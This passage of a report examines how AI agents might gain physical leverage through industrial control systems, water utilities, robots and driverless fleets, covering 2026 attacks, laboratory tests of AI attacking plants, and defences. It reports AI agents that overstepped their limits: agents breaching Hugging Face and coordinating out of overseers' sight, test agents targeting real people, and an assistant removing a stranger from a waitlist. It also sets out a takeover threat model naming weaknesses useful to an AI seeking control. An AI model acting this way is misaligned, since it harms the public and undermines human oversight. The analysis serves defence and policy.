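Investigators also disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos have moderate confidence that it was a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). ESET suspects Sandworm, the military intelligence group accused of the Ukrainian blackouts.

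### Why such attacks have been rare

Preparation for these attacks usually took much longer than the effects lasted. The 2015 intruders spent at least six months preparing a blackout of about six hours, and those in Lviv had access for nine months before a two-day outage. They may have spent some of that time waiting, since an intruder can hold access until it becomes politically useful, but the work itself was also slow.

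Knowledge of one plant is of little use in attacking another, even if both have the same model of controller. Stuxnet, for example, was useful only against Natanz, whereas a method of breaking into one phone works on millions of identical phones.

Intruders also need to understand the plant's physical process. Someone who has taken over a controller sees numbered inputs and outputs, and has to work out which one operates a valve and what happens downstream when that valve closes. Closing it might flood a building or only send water through another pipe. Plant engineers learn this over years from drawings and from walking around the site. An intruder has to steal the drawings or watch the process from inside the network, and watching for longer increases the risk of being caught.

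Physical safety systems limit the damage even when an intruder understands the plant. Relief valves work regardless of the computer's commands, and many turbines have a separate device that stops them if they spin too fast. At the Saudi plant, the safety controllers shut the process down when the intruders made a mistake. An attack that could have caused an explosion usually causes a stoppage instead, which is still costly but far less dangerous.

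Attackers' motives also explain some of the rarity of these attacks. Criminals can usually earn more by locking a company's office computers and demanding a ransom than by damaging its boilers. Governments have the skill, but causing a blackout in a rival country could bring retaliation, so many may keep their access without using it. The small number of past attacks is therefore weaker evidence that they are hard to carry out. The risk of starting a war might not deter an AI agent trying to take control from humanity, though the agent would have reason to fear discovery.

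The practical difficulties may be shrinking as well. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that Dragos has seen several groups, working for different countries, study how to disrupt the processes they gain access to. The groups copied configuration files and alarm data, which intruders used to lack. Dragos calls this the removal of the "last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. That is too strong, because relief valves and plant staff are still in the way. Dragos also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such intruders. The observation is still worrying, because a group that already has this information can act much faster when ordered to.

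Specialised equipment once discouraged hackers because it took expertise and effort to learn. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who think AI models are lowering that barrier, and laboratory tests provide some support for this view.

### American water utilities in 2026

As far as anyone has reported, the attacks of 2026 needed much less preparation. They began in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned on 7 April that hackers affiliated with Iran were breaking into control equipment at water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it (EPA, 2026).

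A larger wave followed in late July. Minnesota said its water systems were attacked on 26 and 27 July, according to TechInformed's *Water cyberattacks span at least seven states, disrupt operations*. The intruders targeted more than 30 municipal systems there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one was in Plymouth. Michigan reported attacks on nine more. Some utilities switched to manual operation or shut down parts of their systems, but officials said the drinking water was still safe, according to MSW Magazine's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026).

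By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. The FBI and EPA's alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that the intruders locked staff out of controllers, so utilities could not monitor some of their equipment and in some cases could not operate it. The physical effects included flooding and loss of pressure.

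Pressure in a water pipe keeps dirty water out by pushing clean water outward through any small cracks. When the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in, and utilities tell customers to boil their water until tests show that it is clean. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities did so in July. An intruder who lowers the pressure can therefore leave thousands of people having to boil their water, without touching the chemicals in a treatment plant.

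The damage varied greatly between utilities, depending on whether the controller operated equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could run it by hand.

Estimates of the scale also vary. Sources told ABC News that at least a dozen states had reported possible intrusions (*At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say*, 2026). CISA later counted more than 100 internet-connected water systems that attackers had targeted in July, and said that none had suffered significant disruption (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). An industry group put the number of systems in the hundreds (Greig, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, 2026). CISA's figure is the safer one because it comes from the agency's own observations, although it may miss intrusions that victims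 did not notice or report.

The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so CISA's count is less than one system in a thousand. That is still a large number of sites for investigators and repair staff to deal with in the same week.

On 30 July, CISA (2026) wrote that the activity had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", which seems at odds with its first alert. The two statements can both be true if "significant" means that a town ran out of water, but residents who had to boil their water for several days might consider that disruption significant too.

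The intruders mostly stopped equipment or locked people out of it. In a partial exception, at least one organisation found that someone had altered the programs in its controllers at several sites. The FBI and EPA do not say what the altered programs did. If the new programs changed how pumps or valves ran, the intruders had begun to control equipment as well as disable it.

Officials suspected Iran, which was at war with the United States, but had not confirmed its involvement when ABC News reported on the attacks in early August. The suspicion is reasonable because the April warning officially linked similar attacks to Iran. The warning is weaker evidence about the July attacks, since other groups could have copied attacks the government had already described publicly. Jones (2026) was still calling the Iran-linked groups suspects on 20 August, in *What we know so far about the hacking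 campaign*.

The intruders, whoever they were, did not need the skills of Stuxnet's developers. Greig reports that many of the devices should never have been on the internet and had default passwords or none. An intruder can lock a utility out of its controller without knowing what the controller does, so the differences between plants hardly matter to someone who only wants to cause disruption. This is probably why the July campaign could spread so widely.

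The recommended precautions are mostly cheap. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to disconnect controllers from the public internet, use strong passwords and practise manual operation. Some controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks program changes until somebody at the site turns it. This is an especially good safeguard against an AI agent, because the agent would have to persuade or trick a person into turning the key.

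Many small utilities have few staff to carry out even simple advice, and older equipment makes it harder. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted by The IT Nerd (2026), says that many industrial systems "simply cannot be replaced easily" and that isolating some of them would disrupt operations. Regulation may help. The SANS Institute's 2025 survey of industrial organisations found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but almost 50 percent fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded, which could explain part of the difference.

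### The British gas plant

In the same month, a cyberattack shut down a small gas-fired power plant in Britain for four days. The public learned of it only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported it. The government then confirmed the incident but did not identify the plant or say who was responsible, according to Stan (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

The site was a peaker plant, which runs only when demand is high. Britain has dozens of them, and many run for only a few hours a week. *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*, by the security company LevelBlue, cites media reports that put the plant's capacity at about 15 megawatts. British demand on a cold winter evening is around 45 gigawatts, or 3,000 times as much. No customers lost power, and the government said the wider energy system was never at risk.

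Newspapers blamed hackers linked to Iran. The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) names the suspected group as CyberAv3ngers, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and specialises in attacking infrastructure. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) notes that Britain had allowed American forces to use its bases for operations against Iran, which is a plausible motive. But SecurityWeek points out that the other newspapers relied largely on the Telegraph's account, so their articles add little to the evidence.

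*Suspected Iran-Linked Cyberattack Shuts UK Power Generator for Four Days* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that staff needed four days to restore the plant. That is far longer than either Ukrainian blackout lasted, though the consequences were much smaller. Recovery may have taken longer partly because nobody urgently needed the plant in July, when demand is low, whereas Ukrainian crews were working to restore power to homes in December. How much effort the attack took is unknown because the authorities have published no technical account.

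The government responded by briefing energy company chiefs on how to protect their equipment, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. The briefing was sensible because an attacker able to shut down one peaker plant might try the others. Losing dozens of them on a cold evening would be more serious, though grid operators hold reserves for sudden losses of supply.

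### Running a plant by hand

The 2015 blackout in Ukraine ended quickly because crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Dispatchers could not close them from the control room because the intruders had disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations.

Restoring the computers took far longer than restoring the power. In late February 2016, two months after the attack, ICS-CERT reported that all the affected companies were still operating under constraints. Customers had electricity, but the companies had to work without some of their usual automation. The length of a blackout can therefore understate the lasting harm an attack does to a utility.

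Manual fallback worked well in Ukraine for reasons that do not apply everywhere. A breaker is either open or closed, so one person can make the short drive to a substation and switch it by hand. The crews were also used to working this way. A chemical plant is much harder to run manually because its controllers make more small adjustments every minute than a person can. The safe choice there is usually to shut the process down, which protects the staff but means the attack still stops production.

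Staffing is the other limit. Suppose a water utility has 20 unstaffed wells and towers, and somebody has to visit each one every four hours to read the level and adjust a pump. If each visit takes half an hour including the drive, that adds up to 60 hours of work a day, or about seven and a half full shifts. A town might manage that for a weekend by cancelling leave and borrowing staff from neighbouring towns, but it would struggle to keep it up for a month, especially if those towns had been attacked too.

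In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report from an industry group called the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cites this figure. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and argues that the ability to keep operating through an attack should be a central aim of American AI security policy.

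A utility that kept most, but not all, of its customers supplied would not meet the standard of "fully", so the 15 percent figure does not mean that 85 percent of plants would stop after two days. The answers are also people's own estimates, which differ within the same industry. The headline of *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) contrasts confident security chiefs with less certain engineers. The engineers' doubts probably deserve more weight, because engineers would have to run the machines.

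An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56 percent of organisations had a written and practised plan for running their control systems in a reduced or manual way during an attack. It asked a different question, so the two figures do not show a decline. They are consistent with many organisations having a plan that would work for only a day or two.

Repairs can easily outlast such a plan, since almost one in five incidents in the institute's 2025 survey took more than a month to fix. Incidents are also becoming more common. A third of the organisations in the 2026 survey reported one (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*), and Zorz gives the increase as 1.7 times. Many of these incidents probably had no physical effect, and part of the increase may come from organisations reporting more of what they find.

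The most useful weakness in this record for an AI agent seeking physical leverage would be the gap between two days of manual operation and a month of repairs. Exploiting it would not give the agent control of any plant, but it could leave a town without a reliable water supply for weeks. The gap would widen if many plants needed the same technicians at once. Utilities could narrow it without new technology by training more people, keeping spare controllers and testing manual procedures for longer than a weekend.

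### How plants differ from fleets of devices

A single industrial site gives an intruder far more physical power than a household device. The Polish heating plant serves nearly half a million customers, while the 600,000 devices in the Mirai botnet could move almost nothing. An intruder in a large plant can also cause harm that no appliance can, such as flooding a street or releasing toxic gas.

Intruders gain access to industrial plants much more slowly than a carmaker reaches its own cars. Tesla changed the behaviour of about two million cars through one channel that it owned, whereas industrial intruders have had to enter each network separately. Where they reached more sites, they gained less control over each one. Stuxnet directed machines at one plant for months, the Ukrainian intruders of 2015 opened breakers at three companies, and the campaign of July 2026 mostly locked people out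 of controllers at a hundred or more water systems.

An AI agent might overcome part of this limit by running many copies of itself, each studying a different plant. Skilled labour has been one of the main costs of these attacks, and copies would reduce it. But the plants would still differ, and each copy would have to deal with the relief valves and staff at its own site. Many simultaneous intrusions would also be more likely to attract attention before all of them were ready.

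Shared suppliers are a more immediate exception to the rule that intruders must break into sites one at a time. The FBI and EPA warn that outside companies had set up networks in similar ways for several of the American victims, which could let intruders reuse a method that worked on one customer against the next. If a supplier keeps its own remote connections to many plants, anyone who took over those connections could reach the plants without breaking into each network separately, much as they could through a manufacturer's update channel. They would still have to learn what each plant's pumps and valves do before they could use them for anything more than disruption.

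## What AI agents have done to industrial systems

As far as anyone has reported, people planned and carried out all industrial attacks since Stuxnet. Researchers have recently tested whether AI agents could do the same work, and some intruders already use AI to prepare.

News reports tend to merge three claims that need different evidence. Several tests support the claim that AI can attack industrial equipment in a laboratory. American agencies and the security company Dragos have documented people using AI against real industrial targets, but only to prepare attacks. There is no public case of an AI attacking an industrial system for its own ends. AI agents have, however, attacked outside companies' computers without being instructed to.

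### Booz Allen's replica plant

The American consulting firm Booz Allen ran the most direct test so far. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a replica of a manufacturing plant in the firm's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The replica had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network had the same layers of separation between offices and machinery as a working factory.

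Booz Allen gave frontier models (the most capable AI models available) eight objectives, and the models met all eight. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the zone that controls the machinery. In the last test, a model found a robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

The firm gave the models the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. In one test, a model still identified a particular device as critical for safety. In another, a model recognised that it could command controllers while showing the operators false readings, as Stuxnet had done at Natanz. A single break-in also gave that model access to fourteen industrial devices, including every controller it had identified.

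It is unfair to compare the sixteen minutes with the six months or more that intruders spent preparing the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, because those intruders had to enter three real companies, stay hidden and coordinate their attacks. Pogorelec offers a better comparison by saying that one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could do, but much faster. That speed matters for defence, because a night-shift technician who needs 20 minutes to investigate an alert would be too late.

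Ordinary defences helped somewhat. Firewalls and internal barriers slowed the models, and security software flagged some of their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. The models often found another way, but this took time, and in a real plant each failed attempt would give staff another chance to notice the intrusion.

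In the test, the models had to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened. Because a person always made the final decision, the test provides only limited evidence about an agent's willingness to move equipment. The approval step only slightly weakens the finding about ability, because it gave the models no technical help.

The isolated laboratory is a more serious limitation. It may have been harder to attack than the worst real sites, such as the water systems whose controllers were open to the internet in July 2026. But a replica has no town depending on it and no engineers with long experience of running it. The robotic arm was also a fairly simple target, because an intruder can see from its movement whether a command worked. Keeping a chemical process in a chosen state for a week would take much more knowledge of the plant. Moving an arm counts as actuation, but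 the test gives little evidence on whether a model could keep control while staff tried to take it back.

Booz Allen also gains from alarming results. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. According to ExecutiveBiz, the firm released an earlier report on AI attackers together with a product that steers attacking AI away from real systems. This doesn't make the results false, but the firm chose the plant, the objectives and the rules, so tests by others are a useful check.

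### The Frenos study of attack plans

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models. The tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan for attacking an industrial system, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three models succeeded in about 90 percent of their attempts.

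The test measured only planning, so a model could succeed without touching a controller. A plan that looks correct can still fail in a plant where somebody has replaced a pump or left a switch in manual mode. Frenos also gave the models information about their targets, which a real intruder would have to steal or gather from inside the network. The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that nine out of ten attacks on real waterworks would succeed.

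Success rates varied very widely between models. Three that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. If the attempts were split equally, at 252 per model, the three best models each produced about 227 successful plans, while the strongest American open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced 13, or 5.2 percent. A low score could mean that a model lacked the skill or that its safeguards made it refuse. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot easily find out which explanation applies.

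The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2 percent of the time. This may matter more than the 90 percent, because a company can watch for misuse of a model it offers online and close accounts, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Sabin writes that freely available models will eventually make such attacks easier. This seems right, because open models have quickly followed the best closed ones in other fields.

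Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models. Its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better setup, with more context and feedback, could have improved their results. Booz Allen similarly argues, in the report that ExecutiveBiz describes, that a model less capable than the most advanced ones can still do real harm if it has good tools, a memory and freedom to act. Both companies sell security services, but the argument is sound, and it applies equally to defenders who use AI.

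Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could disrupt a plant. An AI agent that was poor at controlling machinery could still stop it by accident, as the Triton intruders apparently did in Saudi Arabia. This lack of skill would hinder an agent that needed a working plant, but it could still harm the plant's customers.

### A competition in 2025

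A year before the Booz Allen test, an AI agent could already solve most of the challenges in an industrial security competition. Dragos held the 48-hour online competition in October 2025, with more than 1,000 teams and 34 challenges. The company Alias Robotics entered an AI agent called CAI. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAI briefly led after seven hours, solved 32 challenges and finished sixth. The three best human teams solved 33.

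The agent might have placed higher if its makers hadn't stopped it after 24 hours, when it had as many points as the eventual winners, not counting deductions for hints. It was also the fastest team to reach 10,000 points, in under five and a half hours.

However, the agent used every available hint, and people helped it by fetching the challenges, submitting the answers and giving some small hints of their own. Most of the challenges asked contestants to analyse suspicious programs, network traffic and logs, which is closer to investigating an attack than to carrying one out. The company that built the agent also wrote the paper. The result is good evidence that an AI agent could understand industrial systems as well as strong human specialists, but it provides little evidence about whether one could take over a plant.

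The same paper describes a test on household heat pumps. Alias Robotics had CAI examine one manufacturer's models, and the agent found that it could change their heating settings remotely. The company says this was done without human intervention, though it also calls the assessment semi-autonomous. It reported the problem to the manufacturer and the Spanish authorities in June 2025, and more than 120 days later the weaknesses were still there. A heat pump draws enough current to matter in the appliance attacks that Soltan and colleagues simulated, but this assessment covered only one manufacturer's products and did not involve a botnet. The slow repair is more worrying, since AI can find such problems faster than some manufacturers fix them.

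### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests AI models and has no security products to sell. One of its simulated networks, Cooling Tower, models a seven-stage attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the part of the network that resembles an ordinary office. It is therefore hard to tell from this failure how well the model could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that about a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time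 any model had done so.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7 and 65 percent. If it was 30 percent, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. But a real attacker might not get five attempts, because a waterworks that detected the first might disconnect its controllers before the second. AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The networks were also small, and the models started with access to them.

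AISI has since built a harder test, though not an industrial one. Its Zero Energy network imitates the office systems of a company doing sensitive research, with up-to-date protections and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said that the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

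The result bears on industrial attacks because Mythos Preview could not get past the office part of Cooling Tower in April. A current model would probably do better there. But AISI got this result with the models' safeguards switched off and no security staff responding to alerts. A mistake in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the network was small and tidy, with no real users.

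Cost may be the most important figure in the Zero Energy test. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, whereas GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A hundred runs at $168 would cost less than $17,000, so the need for skilled labour may soon stop limiting attackers to a few targets, though the differences between plants would remain.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for security tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks almost three times as long, and the second almost six times. Mythos Preview and another model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. The estimates are rough because the tasks are self-contained puzzles and only six take eight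 hours or more. The tasks also don't involve industrial plants, and models that get better at breaking into computers may not improve equally at understanding industrial equipment.

### People using AI against real controllers

In August 2026, American agencies warned that intruders were already using AI against industrial equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), advisory AA26-231A, concerns AI-generated tools aimed at a widely used family of industrial controllers from the German company Siemens. The intruders were interested in factories, energy companies, waterworks, chemical plants, food producers and commercial buildings. NSA (2026), the American electronic intelligence agency, stresses in a summary of the advisory that attackers were also targeting other makers' controllers.

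The agencies called the activity "an active threat" and not a theoretical risk, but they judged that the intruders were probably studying their targets and developing their tools to prepare for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory lists the sectors but not the number of sites, so the scale of the campaign is unclear.

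The agencies did not say who the intruders were. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that the warning came about two weeks after the alarm over intrusions at American water utilities. Those intrusions needed little skill, and the timing does not show that AI was behind them.

AI's role in the Siemens campaign was also limited. It wrote tools, while people apparently chose the targets and decided what to do with the access. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to make such tools. The laboratory results make this believable, but the agencies do not say how large the reduction is. AI probably helps most when an intruder wants to do something more complicated than lock people out.

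Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take little effort. He understates how hard the second half has been, since mistakes apparently spoiled both the Triton attack and the most destructive part of the 2016 attack near Kyiv. He has a stronger case about the future, because the Booz Allen models seem to have made up for some of the missing specialist knowledge.

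Dragos reported a case in May in which AI had a larger role. According to Pogorelec, an attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI surveyed their networks and picked out a management system in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed to find a target and plan an approach, but it did not invent a new kind of attack.

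The Mexican case is closer to the work of an AI agent than the Siemens campaign was, because the model identified a water system as potentially valuable on its own. A person still ran the operation and benefited from it. The case also shows that a commercial model's safeguards do not always stop misuse. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a later report that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

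### Defending against faster attackers

The agencies' advice, such as keeping controllers off the internet and installing security fixes, has hardly changed since AI became a concern. This is encouraging, because it means the AI-generated tools depended on known weaknesses. Even an attack that an AI writes in minutes fails if it cannot reach the controller.

However, some owners do not know that their controllers are exposed. The agencies say outside contractors may have set up remote access without the owner realising it, so an operator would have to find such connections before closing them.

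Speed is a harder problem. Traditional monitoring relies on intruders spending days or weeks inside a network, which gives staff time to spot something odd. A plant facing an attack as quick as Booz Allen's fastest run would need protections that work without anyone watching, such as settings that only someone at the site can change. Automatic defences could also help, but a false alarm could shut down the process. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues hope that AI agents will let defenders respond as quickly as attackers act. That would help most with detection, since security fixes often have to wait for a planned shutdown.

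Many operators also lack the money and staff for such work. Sabin reports that the White House, AI companies and security organisations have started programmes to help them. Booz Allen wants governments to set enforceable deadlines for each sector to show that it is ready for AI attackers. The firm would profit from such a rule, but a deadline might still persuade operators to do work they have postponed for years.

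### Agents that acted without instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents had been misusing OpenAI's test systems for weeks. The effects were digital, and the agents did not take over any physical equipment.

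A similar but much smaller incident happened at AISI later that month. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's report that agents had directed unsanctioned activity at "real people and organisations" during a security test. AISI found 19 such actions in 122 attempts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an iTnews article, reports that they came from 10 of the attempts, or about 8 percent. The actions were unsuccessful, and the institute knew of no resulting harm. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the 8 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a publicly available model would do the same.

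These incidents are strong evidence that an AI agent may attack a target nobody told it to attack, but much weaker evidence that agents have goals of their own. Axios observes that in dozens of such breaches, people had set the goal and the agents had improvised the method. An agent that breaks into a company to do better on a test has chosen a forbidden method, which is very different from wanting control over a water supply.

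The difference may not matter much to the victim. Axios also describes an Australian man who asked an AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and removed a stranger from the list. An agent with a task at a factory could cause physical harm in the same way, for example by overriding a limit that kept it from meeting a production target. It could do this without ambition or hostility if it had access to the equipment and too little regard for why the limit was there.

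No public report describes an AI agent doing this to an industrial system, but that is only moderately reassuring. Most of the agents in these incidents were working on security tests, where computers were the natural targets and a pump would have been of no use. Investigators might also have trouble recognising such an attack, because an intruder's tools and traffic may look the same whether a person set the goal or an agent chose the target by itself. In the OpenAI case, the agents were running on the company's own systems, yet researchers did not know that the agents were coordinating through a message board and erased it by accident. A small water utility that found a strange program in its controller would have far less information.

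## Robots and homes that AI systems could control

An intruder who takes over a pump can only run it or stop it. Robots would be more useful to an AI agent because they are designed to follow varied instructions, and some can move around and handle objects. A fleet of capable robots would give an agent directed control and could do physical work for which it now needs people, such as replacing a failed part in a data centre.

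### RAND's warning about general-purpose robots

RAND's warning that a software update could give an adversary control of millions of robots depends on the robots being versatile. Vermeer and colleagues say AI could eventually control robots as a brain controls arms and legs. They worry most about robots that can move around, have dexterous hands and carry a computer powerful enough to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker who found a flaw common to many such robots could give them all harmful instructions, and each robot could work out for itself how to carry them out.

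The onboard computer matters because it could let a robot keep working after someone cuts its network connection. A robot that takes every instruction from a distant server would stop. The hands matter even more, because a robot that can repair a machine with a screwdriver can also use it to damage one. According to the paper, a robot becomes more dangerous as it becomes more useful, and a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

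Robots could also make it harder to recover from an attack. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over much of the repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services. After the Viasat attack, Enercon relied on service teams to visit more than a thousand wind farms. A company that had replaced such teams with robots would struggle to make these repairs if the robots had failed.

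Despite its warning, the paper predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings. Engineers already have well-developed methods for securing computer-controlled machines, and the robotics industry is young enough to adopt them fairly cheaply.

Its proposals cover robot design, security rules and laws. A robot should have only the strength, speed, sensors and computing power its job requires, and if it fails it should move to a safe place and wait there. Laws could ban the riskiest combinations, such as civilian robots with weapons. One suggested rule would let robots receive updates only while they are at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. Another would stop an AGI from writing or installing a robot's control software unless a person authorises and supervises the work.

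Limits on strength are the most convincing of these ideas, because an update cannot make a weak motor stronger. The charging rule would prevent updates in the middle of a job and give defenders a place to block them. But a harmful update with the maker's signature could still reach each robot the next time it charged, which for many robots means within a day. Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to have an encrypted radio link through which authorised people can steer them away from danger. Anyone who gained authorised access to that link would control the robots, so the link would need at least as much protection as the update channel.

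Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans would work. Bans would have economic costs, malicious makers could ignore them, honest makers could obey the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. The researchers therefore prefer specialised robots to general ones, and rules that vary by location, so that a cleaning robot could be allowed in an office but not in a military command centre. They want institutions comparable to aviation regulators in place before highly capable robots become common.

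### How many robots exist and what they can do

Factories were operating 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. Most industrial robots are arms fixed in place, like the one an AI model moved in Booz Allen's laboratory. They can lift and weld with great force, but only within reach, and they depend on people or other machines to bring them parts. A hijacker could ruin a production line or injure a worker, but could not move the arms elsewhere.

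Household robots are more numerous and much weaker. Consumers bought almost 34.2 million of them in 2025, up 37 percent, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figure covers only a sample of suppliers, so the true number is probably higher. A robot vacuum can map a home, film it if it has a camera, and bump into furniture, but it usually cannot pick anything up. In 2025, Roborock began selling a model with a small arm that can lift only about 300 grams, enough for a sock or a slipper.

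Businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, a category that covers deliveries. Pavement delivery robots are a small part of the total. Serve Robotics, an American operator, said in December 2025 that it had built 2,000. These robots can cross a neighbourhood by themselves, but a restaurant worker has to load the meal and the customer has to take it out. The International Federation of Robotics says renting is already the main business model for transport robots in the United States. A supplier that rents out robots has good reason to keep remote access to them, so renting could give a single company access to more machines.

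Driverless cars are far heavier and travel further. Waymo had about 4,000 in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The American regulator's November inquiry covered 2,895 vehicles, which may be only part of the fleet. Waymo reportedly also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

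The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 driverless taxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), though some of these may not be taxis. Together the three companies had about 8,600 vehicles. This total excludes Baidu, whose Apollo Go service covered 30 cities by October.

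*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, and that its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. In Guangzhou, Pony AI's cars serve a connected area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. The cars still need people to repair them and, as Stumpf notes, remote staff to help them. Pony AI has also begun producing a driverless light truck. Trucks would be more useful than taxis to an AI agent trying to move equipment, but a person or machine would have to load them.

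Most robots can either move freely or handle objects, but not both. Humanoids could do both, but few exist. Manufacturers sold about 7,000 in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, and many of those went to research institutions or to companies collecting data to improve AI models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Carmakers, which were among the first to try humanoids, typically had fewer than a hundred in a plant.

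Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. The 2026 figure would be almost 13 times the 2025 sales, although the bank may be counting types of robot that the International Federation of Robotics excludes. The federation is more cautious, citing high training and maintenance costs, unsettled safety standards and a weak business case, especially in industry.

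Humanoids also often need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. This limits what an agent could do with them today, but the connection that carries a human operator's commands could also carry an AI's. An AI that learned the operator's job could therefore use robots already in service. Better software would then matter more than new hardware, and RAND's warning is sound on this point. Worn joints and empty batteries would still limit how long the robots could work without human help.

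### The DJI vacuums and the manipulated assistant

In February 2026, The Verge reported that Sammy Azdoufal was trying to drive his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller when he found that he could access about 7,000 vacuums owned by other people in 24 countries. He could have steered them, watched through their cameras and listened through their microphones. Azdoufal, who had used an AI coding assistant for the project, made the problem public instead of exploiting it, and DJI fixed it with automatic updates.

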